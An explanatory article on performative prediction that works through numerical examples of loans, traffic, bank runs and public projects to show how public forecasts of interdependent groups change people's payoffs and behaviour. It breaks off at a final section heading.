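# How a public forecast of a group's behaviour changes the payoffs of the people it forecasts

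## Forecasts that change the behaviour of one person at a time

An election poll and a credit score are both forecasts of what people will do, and both can change what they forecast. Voters who read that one candidate is far ahead may stay at home or give up on a third candidate who has no chance. A bank charges a higher interest rate to a loan applicant it rates as likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Machine learning researchers call prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one.

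The poll and the credit score differ in how many people react to the same forecast, and in whether one person's reaction affects the others. A poll is a *public forecast*, a prediction of a group's behaviour (or its result) that members of the group see before they act. Thousands of voters read the same figure, and what each can achieve with a ballot depends on what the others do after reading it. A credit score concerns a single applicant, whose ability to repay depends on their own interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, draw the same contrast between macroeconomics, where one central forecast about the whole economy influences events, and machine learning, where each of many individual predictions influences one person. Machine-learning theorists have concentrated on the individual case, and recent work on groups uses their vocabulary.

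### The standard framework

Ordinary machine learning assumes that new data will resemble old data. A bank, for example, fits a predictor to records of past borrowers and expects new borrowers to resemble them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction*. They write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers that define a predictor, $z$ for one person's record (features such as income, together with the outcome), and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss, which measures how badly the predictor does on that record.

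Their main device is the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which assigns to each predictor the population of records that appears once the bank uses it. The map has no memory: the same predictor always produces the same data, whatever the bank used before. *Performative risk* is the average loss of a predictor on the data that it produces itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

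Here $\theta$ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. A predictor has *performative optimality* if no alternative has a lower performative risk, with each alternative facing the data that it would produce:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

*Performative stability* is a more modest property. It holds the data fixed at what the current predictor produces and requires only that no alternative do better on those data:

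$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Stability matters because of what institutions do in practice when their predictions go stale, which is to collect fresh data and fit the predictor again. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization; a plainer name is *repeated retraining*. Each round replaces the predictor in use, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, with the one that has the lowest average loss on the data that $\theta_{\text{old}}$ produced:

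$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A predictor is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. A bank can check for stability by refitting its predictor to the data it has and seeing whether the predictor changes. It cannot use those data to check for optimality, because they do not show how people would have behaved under a predictor it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, since the data a bank collects while using one give it no reason to change it.

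### One applicant, two different best scores

Suppose a lender gives an applicant a score $s$, the forecast probability of repayment, and a better score brings a lower interest rate. The applicant's true chance of repaying is

$$r(s)=0.49+0.3\,s,$$

so it runs from 49 percent at the lowest score to 79 percent at the highest. The lender sees a long run of such applicants, each of whom reacts only to their own score, and measures its loss by squared error: the outcome $y$ is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and the loss is $(y-s)^2$.

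Refitting under squared error sets the score equal to the repayment rate in the latest data. A stable score must therefore satisfy $s=0.49+0.3s$, which gives $s=0.70$. Lenders who start with a different score converge to 0.70 by retraining. A lender who starts at 0.50 observes 64 percent repayment and moves to 0.64, then to 0.682, then to 0.695. Each round reduces the distance from 0.70 to 30 percent of what it was.

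The optimal score takes the applicant's reaction into account. The performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(s)=r(s)\bigl(1-r(s)\bigr)+\bigl(r(s)-s\bigr)^2=0.49-0.68\,s+0.4\,s^2,$$

and its minimum lies at $s=0.85$. At that score the applicant repays with probability 0.745, so the forecast is too high by more than ten points. Yet the lender's expected loss is 0.201, against 0.210 at the stable score. The inflated score makes repayment likelier, and a likelier repayment is easier to predict.

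Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two effects *learning* and *steering*. Moving from the stable score of 0.70 to 0.85 is worse for learning, because it would raise the loss by 0.0225 if the data stayed as they were at the stable score. Steering, through the change in the applicant's behaviour, then lowers the loss by 0.0315, and the lender gains the difference. The example is a case of the biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues analyse. Measured from one half, their stable score is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and their optimal score is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\mu$ is the part of the outcome that the score does not affect and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the reaction (here 0.14 and 0.3). The two scores coincide only when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

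The gap can be much larger when the reaction to the score is stronger. Let the chance of repayment be $0.1+0.8s$. The stable score is now 0.50, retraining converges to it, and half the applicants repay, exactly as forecast. But the expected loss there is 0.25, the highest that any score produces. A score of 1 would give 90 percent repayment and a loss of 0.10. A score of 0 would give 90 percent default and the same loss, so a lender who looks only at squared error has no reason to prefer one over the other. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a predictor can match outcomes under every test of calibration (agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) and still have the worst performative risk of all the predictors under comparison. Because a stable score can have a high loss, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo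 and Zrnic, 2021) turned from stability to methods that lower performative risk directly.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor under three conditions. The loss must be *smooth*: its slope changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data or the predictor. It must be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward everywhere with curvature at least $\gamma$, like the inside of a bowl. And the response must be mild. If the predictor changes by some distance, the data may change by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, where the change in the data is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Retraining converges whenever

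$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The proof follows two predictors, a distance $d$ apart, through one round. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so by smoothness the slopes of the average loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. If the loss has curvature $\gamma$, this difference moves its lowest point by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and if this factor is below one, the predictors converge to a single point. For squared error, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the factor reduces to $\varepsilon$. In the first loan example this is 0.3, the factor by which the lender's gap shrank each round.

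Perdomo and colleagues also show, with a counterexample for each condition, that retraining can fail when any one is missing:

- **Without strong convexity**, take the loss $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and an outcome $y=\varepsilon\theta$. Any positive $\theta$ produces positive outcomes, against which the best choice is $-1$. That choice produces negative outcomes, against which the best choice is $1$. Retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, because a flat loss has no bowl to hold the minimum near its old place.
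- **Without smoothness**, a loss with a sharp kink lets a small change in the data throw the minimum from one kink to another. Their example swings between $2$ and $-1/(2\varepsilon)$.
- **With too strong a response**, take squared error and an outcome of $1+\varepsilon\theta$. At $\varepsilon=2$, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. At $\varepsilon=1$ no stable point exists at all.

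A response that jumps is even worse. Suppose a school tutors every student whose forecast chance of graduating is one half or less, and that tutored students always graduate while the rest never do. If the forecast is 0, students are tutored and graduate, so retraining moves the forecast to 1. Students then get no tutoring and drop out, so retraining moves it back to 0. Real cutoffs have less extreme effects, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduation does jump at the threshold for help.

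Two results from 2026 loosen these conditions. Farina and Perdomo let the institution choose at random among several predictors. They prove that a mixture of the predictors generated by a standard online learning algorithm is approximately stable on average, however the population responds, and that it becomes more stable the longer the algorithm runs. In the tutoring example, the school would alternate between forecasts just above and just below one half. Half of its students would then graduate, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting records. A single stable predictor may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can belong to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

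Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps the single predictor and adds a penalty on large predictions. If the outcome responds linearly to the prediction with strength $b$, retraining with a penalty of weight $\delta$ converges whenever $|b|<1+\delta$. With $\delta=3$, the runaway sequence 0, 1, 3, 7 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and approaches 0.5. But 0.5 is stable only under the penalty, and the stable point of the original problem is $-1$. Hardt shows how to recover the original stable point by calculating $b$ from two consecutive updates. The same method works for the loan, where the score moved by 0.14 and then by 0.042. The strength of the reaction is therefore 0.042/0.14 = 0.3, which gives a stable score of 0.70 without further retraining.

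The theory is much better developed than the evidence from actual deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of predictors and observing the results. Most experiments instead add an assumed reaction to an existing data set. Perdomo and colleagues did this with 18,357 credit records, letting simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. This simulation confirms the mathematics on realistic features, but it cannot show how strongly real borrowers react.

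### The reactions of other people

The definition of the distribution map covers any reaction, including reactions to other people, but researchers fill in the map with models that leave other people out. In the credit simulation, an applicant with features $x$ chooses new features $x'$ to maximize $u(x',\theta)-c(x',x)$, the benefit of a better score minus the cost of the change. No other applicant appears in the formula. In Perdomo's 2025 model, too, a person's outcome depends only on that person's features and forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this property *locality*. It holds for a student's risk score if the school can help everyone who needs help. It fails if tutoring is scarce, because giving hours to a student with a high risk score leaves fewer for others. It also fails for car navigation, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes that other drivers choose.

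Góis and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024), identify the same assumption in earlier work, where a loan applicant adapts to the score and ignores how everyone else adapts. Whether the assumption holds also affects what an experiment can measure. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) that when predictions about one person affect another's outcome, changing one person's prediction no longer has the same effect as changing the predictor for everybody. A lender could learn the reaction of 0.3 by varying a few scores, but a navigation company that rerouted a few cars would learn little about the effect of rerouting all of them.

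A two-player game is enough to introduce the terms game theory uses for such cases. Ana and Ben leave a stadium at the same time, and each takes either the main road or a side road. The table gives their driving times in minutes, with Ana's first.

| | Ben: main road | Ben: side road |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: main road** | 30, 30 | 20, 25 |
| **Ana: side road** | 25, 20 | 40, 40 |

An agent's *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. Here it is the negative of the driving time, so shorter trips have higher payoffs. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the agent expects the others to do. If Ana expects Ben to take the main road, her best response is the side road, which would take her 25 minutes instead of 30. If she expects him to take the side road, her best response is the main road, which would take her 20 minutes instead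 of 40. If she is unsure and gives probability $q$ to his taking the main road, her expected driving time is $20+10q$ minutes on the main road and $40-15q$ minutes on the side road, so she prefers the main road when $q$ is below 0.8.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Ana taking the main road and Ben the side road is an equilibrium, because switching would lengthen Ana's trip from 20 minutes to 40 and Ben's from 25 to 30. They would also be in equilibrium if they swapped roads. If both took the main road, they would not be, because either driver could save five minutes by switching. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, uses the same concept for settings with several predictive models, such as those of competing lenders, whereas Ana and Ben receive predictions.

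The loan applicant also chooses a best response, but needs to know only the score and how hard it is to change. Ana needs some expectation of which road Ben will take, and she can get one from a forecast. Suppose a navigation app shows both drivers a 90 percent chance that Ben will take the main road. If Ana believes it, her best response is the side road, even though the app has predicted nothing about her. Ben can work out that she will take the side road, so his best response is the main road.

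## What changes when the people forecast depend on one another

The forecast that sent Ana to the side road was about Ben. A loan applicant, by contrast, reacts to a score about themselves. Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action, $f_i$ for the forecast about that agent, and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. The loan applicant solves

$$\max_{a_i}\; u_i(a_i,f_i),$$

so the forecast is part of the payoff. A driver solves

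$$\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim b_i(f)}\,\pi_i(a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the driver's payoff, $f$ is the whole public forecast and $b_i(f)$ is what the driver believes about the others after reading it. The forecast no longer appears in the payoff. It matters only through the belief.

*Interdependence* means that an agent's payoff $\pi_i$ depends on $a_{-i}$, the actions of the other agents being forecast. Góis and colleagues use this form in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, except that only an agent's neighbours in a network affect its payoff. We can check for interdependence by keeping Ana on the main road and changing which road Ben takes. Her trip is ten minutes longer if he is on the main road too, so her payoff depends on his choice. If a bank has enough money to lend to every sound applicant, changing what one of them does has no effect on another's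 payoff.

### From the forecast to the payoffs

Suppose Ana and Ben each start out thinking that the other is equally likely to take either road. Each expects 25 minutes on the main road and 32.5 on the side road, so both take the main road and both need 30 minutes. The app's forecast that Ben will probably take the main road changes this in five steps:

1. The app publishes its figure of 90 percent.
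2. Ana raises her own estimate from 50 to 90 percent.
3. Her best response changes, because she now expects 29 minutes on the main road and 26.5 on the side road.
4. She takes the side road, and Ben stays on the main road.
5. Her trip takes 25 minutes instead of 30, and Ben's takes 20 instead of 30.

Ben gains ten minutes from a forecast about himself, and he gains them only because Ana read it.

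The chain can break at the second step. *Trust* is the weight an agent gives to the public forecast relative to its own expectation of others. With trust $\tau$, Ana's estimate becomes $0.9\tau+0.5(1-\tau)$. She changes roads only if this exceeds 0.8, so $\tau$ must be greater than 0.75. At a trust of 0.7, the forecast doesn't change her choice. Góis and colleagues combine the two expectations in this way and let trust rise or fall with the forecaster's past accuracy.

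The chain can also break at the third step. If noise from Ben's car bothered Ana equally on both roads, it would lower her payoff without changing her best response. A forecast can change a person's behaviour only if other people's actions affect the *difference* between the payoffs of that person's options.

When they do, a small change in the forecast can have a large effect. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) uses a game in which each person decides whether to join a public project. Someone who joins receives

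$$\theta_i+\beta N-p,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's private value for taking part, $N$ is the number who join, $p$ is the cost and $\beta$ is the benefit that each participant brings to every other. Someone who stays out receives nothing. If $\beta$ is zero, each person faces a separate decision, and a forecast of $N$ is of no use to anyone.

Suppose a hundred people each have a private value of 2 and a cost of 12.1, with $\beta=0.2$. A person who expects 49 others to join would lose 0.1 by joining, and one who expects 50 would gain 0.1. So if everyone believes the forecast, raising it from 49 to 50 raises participation from zero to a hundred. In the first loan example, raising the score by one point raised the repayment rate by only 0.3 points.

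The jump is less abrupt when people differ. If private values are spread evenly over a range of width $w$, each additional person in the forecast brings in about $100\beta/w$ actual participants, which is half a person when $w$ is 40 and two people when $w$ is 10. This ratio corresponds to $\varepsilon$, the strength of the reaction, so retraining settles down when $w$ is 40 and overshoots when $w$ is 10. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of ratio for people choosing between two time slots: the weight they put on crowding divided by the width of the range of their preferences.

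Equally accurate forecasts can lead to different *welfare*, the sum of the payoffs of the agents being forecast. In the project game, a forecast that nobody will join and a forecast that all hundred will join are both exactly right if people believe them, but welfare is zero in the first case and 990 in the second.

Retraining also cannot raise welfare directly, because the people in its data have already acted and their welfare is the same whichever predictor one tries. Góis and colleagues point out that a predictor affects welfare only through steering, which means changing what people do. Accuracy did not guarantee high welfare even for the single loan applicant, since scores of 0 and 1 had the same loss. When people depend on one another, the group can do badly even if everyone responds as well as possible to an accurate forecast.

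### Several predictors of one population

"Multi-agent performative prediction" usually refers to a different problem, in which several predictors make forecasts about the same population. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of competing mapping apps. Each company forecasts travel times, and the actual times depend on all the companies' forecasts. The companies are the players in this game, while the drivers appear only in the distribution map, where their strategic behaviour is "abstracted away to an aggregate level". Narang and colleagues leave modelling both companies and drivers as players to future work.

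Competition among predictors and dependence among the people they forecast can each occur without the other. In a town with a single navigation app, no predictors compete, but drivers still slow one another down. Ten banks with ample funds may compete for the same borrowers even though no borrower's loan depends on another's.

Research on several predictors is mainly about whether their models converge. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies predictors that are like hedge funds forecasting a price. Each fund's forecast pushes the price in the opposite direction, in proportion to the fund's capital, and the funds adjust their models in rounds. If the adjustments are small enough relative to the funds' combined influence, the models converge to a single stable point, which in this setting is also optimal. But for any fixed size of adjustment, a large enough combined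 influence can produce mathematical chaos, in which two paths from different starting points can repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. Adding more funds can therefore make the system unpredictable, however small each fund's adjustments are.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, take into account which predictor affects which. Their *reflexivity matrix* has the entries

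$$\Gamma_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{\mu_i}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly a change in predictor $j$ disturbs predictor $i$'s retraining problem, and the denominator is the curvature of predictor $i$'s loss, which limits the effect. The *spectral radius* of the matrix is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round as it spreads through the network. If the radius is below one, retraining converges to a unique stable set of predictors. With a single predictor, this condition reduces to the earlier one, $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. For radii above one, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which the excess loss of any learner with only local information grows in proportion to time, for a period that lengthens as the radius approaches one.

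A ring of nine predictors shows why the pattern of influence matters. Suppose each predictor affects only the next one, with strength 0.5. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.5 at the next predictor, then to 0.25, and to about 0.002 by the time it returns to the first. The spectral radius is 0.5, so the system is stable. The condition of Narang and colleagues uses the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, which is 1.5 here, too high to guarantee convergence. Farina and Perdomo avoid such conditions by extending their result on random mixtures to several predictors.

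Economists also use spectral radii to study games on networks, where one agent's action directly affects another's payoff, as Ben's choice of road affects Ana's payoff. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that the reflexivity matrix instead describes how one predictor's model changes the data on which another predictor trains.

### Applicants who raise each other's costs

*Strategic classification* is the study of people who, like the simulated credit applicants, change their features to get a better decision. It usually treats each person as acting alone. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds the harm that people do to one another. In one example, a university counts the books in applicants' homes. A few parents can cheaply fill an attic with unread books, but if all parents do so, books become expensive. Similarly, one student who exaggerates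 their class rank may escape notice, but if many students claim to be top of the same class, they may prompt an audit.

To the usual benefit of a better score and cost of changing features, their model adds a harm that depends on everyone's changes. Suppose that raising a feature by $d$ brings an applicant a benefit of $0.6d$ at a cost of $d^2$. A lone applicant would choose $d=0.3$. Now let two applicants face a bank that becomes stricter as they manipulate more, so that each suffers a harm of $(d_1+d_2)^2$, a form that Hossain and colleagues suggest for loans. The first applicant's best response is

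$$d_1=0.15-\tfrac{1}{2}d_2,$$

and in equilibrium both choose 0.1, for a payoff of 0.01 each. Had both stopped at 0.06, each would have received 0.018. Hossain and colleagues prove that such a game has exactly one equilibrium when the cost is quadratic and the harm is smooth, convex and symmetric between each pair of applicants. An institution can compute that equilibrium and train its classifier to allow for it.

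These applicants meet the definition of interdependence, but they have no public forecast. The bank announces a scoring rule, and each applicant must work out what the other will do. If the bank also published an estimate of the average manipulation, it would change their choices. An applicant who read an estimate of zero would choose 0.15, and one who read an estimate of 0.1 would choose 0.1.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish their model from strategic classification on graphs, which Eilat and colleagues studied in 2023. In that work, people are interdependent because the classifier uses the features of a person's neighbours in a network to classify that person. The classifier's designer created this link and could remove it by scoring each person separately, whereas Ana and Ben would delay each other even without a navigation app.

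### Groups that steer the predictor, and agents that predict each other

In *algorithmic collective action*, people coordinate changes to their data to steer a learning system. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies groups whose members alter their records in an agreed way so that a classifier learns to associate the alteration with an outcome the group wants. The influence that matters here is the people's influence on the predictor.

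Members still depend on one another, since a signal from a few people may be too weak for the classifier to learn. Their success also depends on how well they coordinate. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, 2025) reports experiments in which coordination errors cut one collective's success rate from 100 percent to just under 60 percent, and a collective with twice the members but four times the noise did worse than the smaller one. Separate groups can also affect each other's success. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on a group's success that the group can compute with only partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and plans. But the members act on an agreement, so a public forecast would play a part only if someone published an estimate of how many people would join and potential members read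 it before deciding.

Agents can also predict each other without a public forecaster. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained artificial agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One kind of agent used its own predictive model to choose actions, then retrained the model on the resulting games. Weis and colleagues compare this loop to performative prediction and define a *predictive equilibrium* as a set of models, one for each agent, that are each the best available predictor of the games the agents produce together. Agents that played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against each other ended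 up defecting, as did agents that received a description of their opponent in advance.

In *open-source games*, a program reads its opponent's code before it acts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will defect. If its proofs are sound, the program never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The outcome is harder to see when two copies meet, because each defects only if it first proves that the other will. The paper shows that designs that look cooperative can defect against each other, and that designs that look uncooperative can cooperate.

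A public forecaster faces a similar circularity, because the forecast has to account for how people react to it. But in both earlier settings each agent makes its own prediction, and the predictions may disagree. A public forecast instead gives everyone the same figure, and readers can know that others have seen it.

### Loans, beaches and diseases

Whether people depend on one another can change with the circumstances of a forecast. They may also affect one another's payoffs without affecting what the forecaster predicts, so interdependence differs from performativity.

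| What is forecast | Do reactions change it? | Do people's payoffs depend on each other's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Default on a loan, with ample credit | Yes | No |
| The lowest score that earns a loan, with rationed credit | Yes | Yes |
| Sunshine at a beach | No | Yes |
| The crowd at a beach | Yes | Yes |
| One patient's return to hospital | Yes | No |
| Infections in a city | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a bank can make only 100 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. The applicants then depend on one another, because one applicant's higher score can push another out of the top 100. When the bank publishes the cutoff it expects, it is forecasting a result of the applicants' own behaviour. If it forecasts that a score of 700 will be enough, applicants just below 700 have a reason to spend money on raising their scores. If 50 of them succeed, 150 people will score at least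 700, and 50 of those 150 will get no loan.

The beach is a more awkward case. A forecast of sunshine can fill it, and each visitor would enjoy the day more with fewer others there. A reader of the forecast may anticipate the crowd and stay at home. Beliefs about other people therefore affect choices and welfare, as they do on the road, but people's reactions can't make the forecast wrong because they don't affect the weather. Fybish and Susnjak accordingly mention weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common. A forecast that the beach will be 90 percent full is different because it concerns what its readers will do.

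A health forecast can cover thousands of patients without making any of them depend on one another. A hospital may predict that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge and prevent the return by arranging extra care. This does not affect other patients unless the care is limited, for example if nurses can make only twenty follow-up visits a week. Fybish and Susnjak note that patients who know how the system works might exaggerate their symptoms to qualify for help. If the number of visits is fixed, each patient who succeeds would take a visit away from another.

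In an epidemic, people's payoffs depend on one another even when nothing is in short supply. A person's risk on a train depends on how many infected passengers are travelling. A high projection persuades some people to stay at home, which lowers the risk for those who travel. A person who expects others to stay at home therefore has less reason to do the same. The projection can prove wrong because people responded to it. Góis and colleagues cite philosophical work on pandemic models, according to which such failures can erode trust in later forecasts, even if the projection would have been accurate without the response.

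### Who modelled it first

Góis and colleagues describe their model as "the first setting with inherent interdependence among predicted agents". This claim is too broad if it covers all research on forecasting. They cite Herbert Simon's 1954 article on how published election predictions affect voting, and Hossain and colleagues note that economists have studied how people affect one another through shared resources for over a century.

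The closest precedent is the 2018 paper by Geiger and colleagues on roads, cafeterias and other shared facilities. A central assistant publishes a forecast of congestion, and each user picks the time slot with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is right. The payoff depends on the user's own slot and on a part of the outcome that this choice does not affect. In the small-scale version of the model, that part is the list of everyone else's choices, so the users are interdependent as defined above. The forecast affects their expected payoffs only by changing what they expect others to do. Geiger and colleagues also connected self-fulfilling forecasts to Nash equilibria and tested a forecasting method in a real cafeteria. The paper appeared two years before Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction and six years before the model of Góis and colleagues, whose paper does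 not cite it.

The claim is more defensible within the machine-learning literature published under the name performative prediction. Earlier multi-agent work there had concentrated on several predictors, whereas Góis and colleagues explicitly made the predicted agents' payoffs depend on one another's actions. They also let trust in the forecast change with experience, while the shared-facilities model of Geiger and colleagues assumes that users believe forecasts completely. Geiger and colleagues chose accuracy as the assistant's goal, partly because an assistant can measure accuracy directly but not users' payoffs, and they acknowledged that an equilibrium may be bad for the users. Góis and colleagues made welfare a goal in its own right and found that repeated retraining for accuracy can drive welfare to its minimum.

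## When people want to do what others do, and when they want the opposite

Ana wants the road that Ben avoids, while the hundred people in the project game want to join if enough others join. A public forecast that many others will choose an action therefore makes it less attractive to Ana and Ben, but more attractive to people in the project game. Actions are *strategic complements* if they become more attractive to each agent as more others take them, and *strategic substitutes* if they become less attractive.

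Withdrawals in a bank run are complements. Suppose a bank has enough cash to repay 30 of its 100 depositors at short notice. A depositor who expects 10 withdrawals can safely leave their money in the bank, but one who expects 60 should withdraw quickly, because people at the back of the queue will get nothing. If a newspaper forecasts that the bank will run out of cash, all 100 depositors have a reason to withdraw, and the bank runs out of cash. This is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, a public forecast that comes true at least partly because people react to it.

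Trips on a crowded road are substitutes. If a radio station forecasts that 60 of 100 drivers will take the main road rather than an equally good side road, its listeners have a reason to take the side road. If enough of them do, the main road ends up emptier than the side road. The station has then made a *self-defeating forecast*, a public forecast that fails because people react to it.

Which case applies depends on how the difference between the payoff from an action and the payoff from its alternative changes as more people act. In the project game, each additional participant raises this difference by $\beta$, so decisions to join are complements. For Ana, the main road loses its advantage over the side road if Ben takes it too, so the drivers' choices of the main road are substitutes. Some actions change from complements to substitutes as more people take them. Going to a restaurant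 is an example, because the restaurant is dull when it is empty and slow when it is full.

### Trackers and hermits

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) builds a model with two types of people. *Trackers* do what they expect most others to do, and *hermits* do the opposite. Bank depositors and voters who like to vote for the winner are trackers, while drivers are hermits.

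Each person has a threshold. A tracker acts if the share of others they expect to act is above the threshold, and a hermit acts if it is below. A depositor with a threshold of 70 percent keeps an account open only if they expect more than 70 percent of the others to do so. A driver who likes both roads equally has a threshold of 50 percent, and one who prefers the main road has a higher threshold for taking it. After each round, people compare the share they expected, $Z$, with the share who acted, $Y$, and correct a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

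$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t+\alpha\,(Y_t-Z_t).$$

Palacio-Vera works out the consequences with diagrams. The algebra is short if thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same expectation. A fraction $Z$ of the trackers then have thresholds below $Z$ and act, while a fraction $1-Z$ of the hermits have thresholds above $Z$ and act. If hermits make up a share $h$ of the group, the total is

$$Y=h(1-Z)+(1-h)Z=h+(1-2h)Z.$$

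As long as the group contains some hermits, the only expectation that turns out to be right is one half. The table shows what happens when something disturbs that expectation and people correct their whole error each round ($\alpha=1$).

| Share of hermits | Effect of expecting 10 points more | Path after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points fewer act | Swings of constant size |
| 75% | 5 points fewer act | Swings that halve each round |
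| 50% | No change | Immediate return to one half |
| 25% | 5 points more act | Gradual return from one side |
| 0% | 10 points more act | No return |

If hermits correct only part of their error each round, their swings shrink. The distance from one half is multiplied by $1-2\alpha h$ each round, so if pure hermits ($h=1$) correct 60 percent of their error ($\alpha=0.6$), each swing is a fifth as large as the one before.

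In a group with enough hermits, people's corrections bring them back to the same share whether or not they believed the forecast. A forecaster who can work out that share may therefore publish it and eventually be right without knowing how much people trust the forecast, though a forecast for tomorrow can still be wrong. Palacio-Vera adds that the group must settle before circumstances change the share it is heading for.

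When people want only to do what others do, their expectations alone determine how many act. In Palacio-Vera's model, a forecast that seven eighths will act comes true if everyone fully believes it. If people expect only half the published figure, seven sixteenths act. A forecaster who knows that people will halve the figure could privately predict the right number while publishing the wrong one.

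Pure trackers can confirm any forecast only if their thresholds are evenly spread. Suppose the thresholds instead cluster around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If everyone believes a forecast of 30 percent, only the 16 percent of trackers with thresholds below that will act, and participation will fall close to zero in later rounds. Palacio-Vera assumes normally distributed thresholds, which cluster in this way, so only a few forecasts should come true even in a group of trackers.

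### How strongly a forecast moves a group

Many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much to spend or how many hours to work. Let $y$ be the group's average action, $P$ the public forecast of it, $t$ the trust people place in the forecast, and $b$ the pull of others' behaviour. The pull is positive for complements and negative for substitutes:

$$y=a+b\,[\,tP+(1-t)\,y\,].$$

The bracket contains what people expect of one another. Like Ana's estimate, this is a weighted average of the forecast and their own expectation, which in this example is correct. The constant $a$ is what they would do if they expected an average of zero. Solving for $y$ shows that a one-point rise in the forecast moves the average action by

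$$\frac{bt}{1-b(1-t)}.$$

When trust $t$ is 0.5, one more point in the forecast has a direct effect of $bt$, which is 0.4 points up if $b=0.8$ and 0.4 points down if $b=-0.8$. The total effects are 0.67 points up and 0.29 points down.

The totals differ in size because people also anticipate one another's reactions. With complements, the first rise of 0.4 gives everyone a reason to go up by another 0.16, then 0.064, and so on, for a total rise of 0.67. With substitutes, the first fall of 0.4 gives people a reason to move back up by 0.16, then down by 0.064, and so on, until they end 0.29 below where they started. Anticipation amplifies the direct effect of a forecast when actions are complements and dampens it when they are substitutes. For a loan applicant who reacts only to their own score, the effect would stop at the first step.

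Suppose that both groups would average 50 if the forecast were 50 (so $a$ is 10 for the complements and 90 for the substitutes), but the forecaster publishes 60 by mistake. The group with complements then averages 56.7, which makes the forecast look nearly right. The group with substitutes averages 47.1, so the forecaster's error grows from 10 points to almost 13.

Trust matters much more when actions are substitutes. At full trust, everyone takes the forecast at face value, and the effect of one point is $b$, which is 0.8 in size, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Reducing trust from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the effect by 17 percent for complements and by 64 percent for substitutes. The dampening comes from people who consider how the forecast's other readers will react to it.

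### A bar that is pleasant until everyone goes

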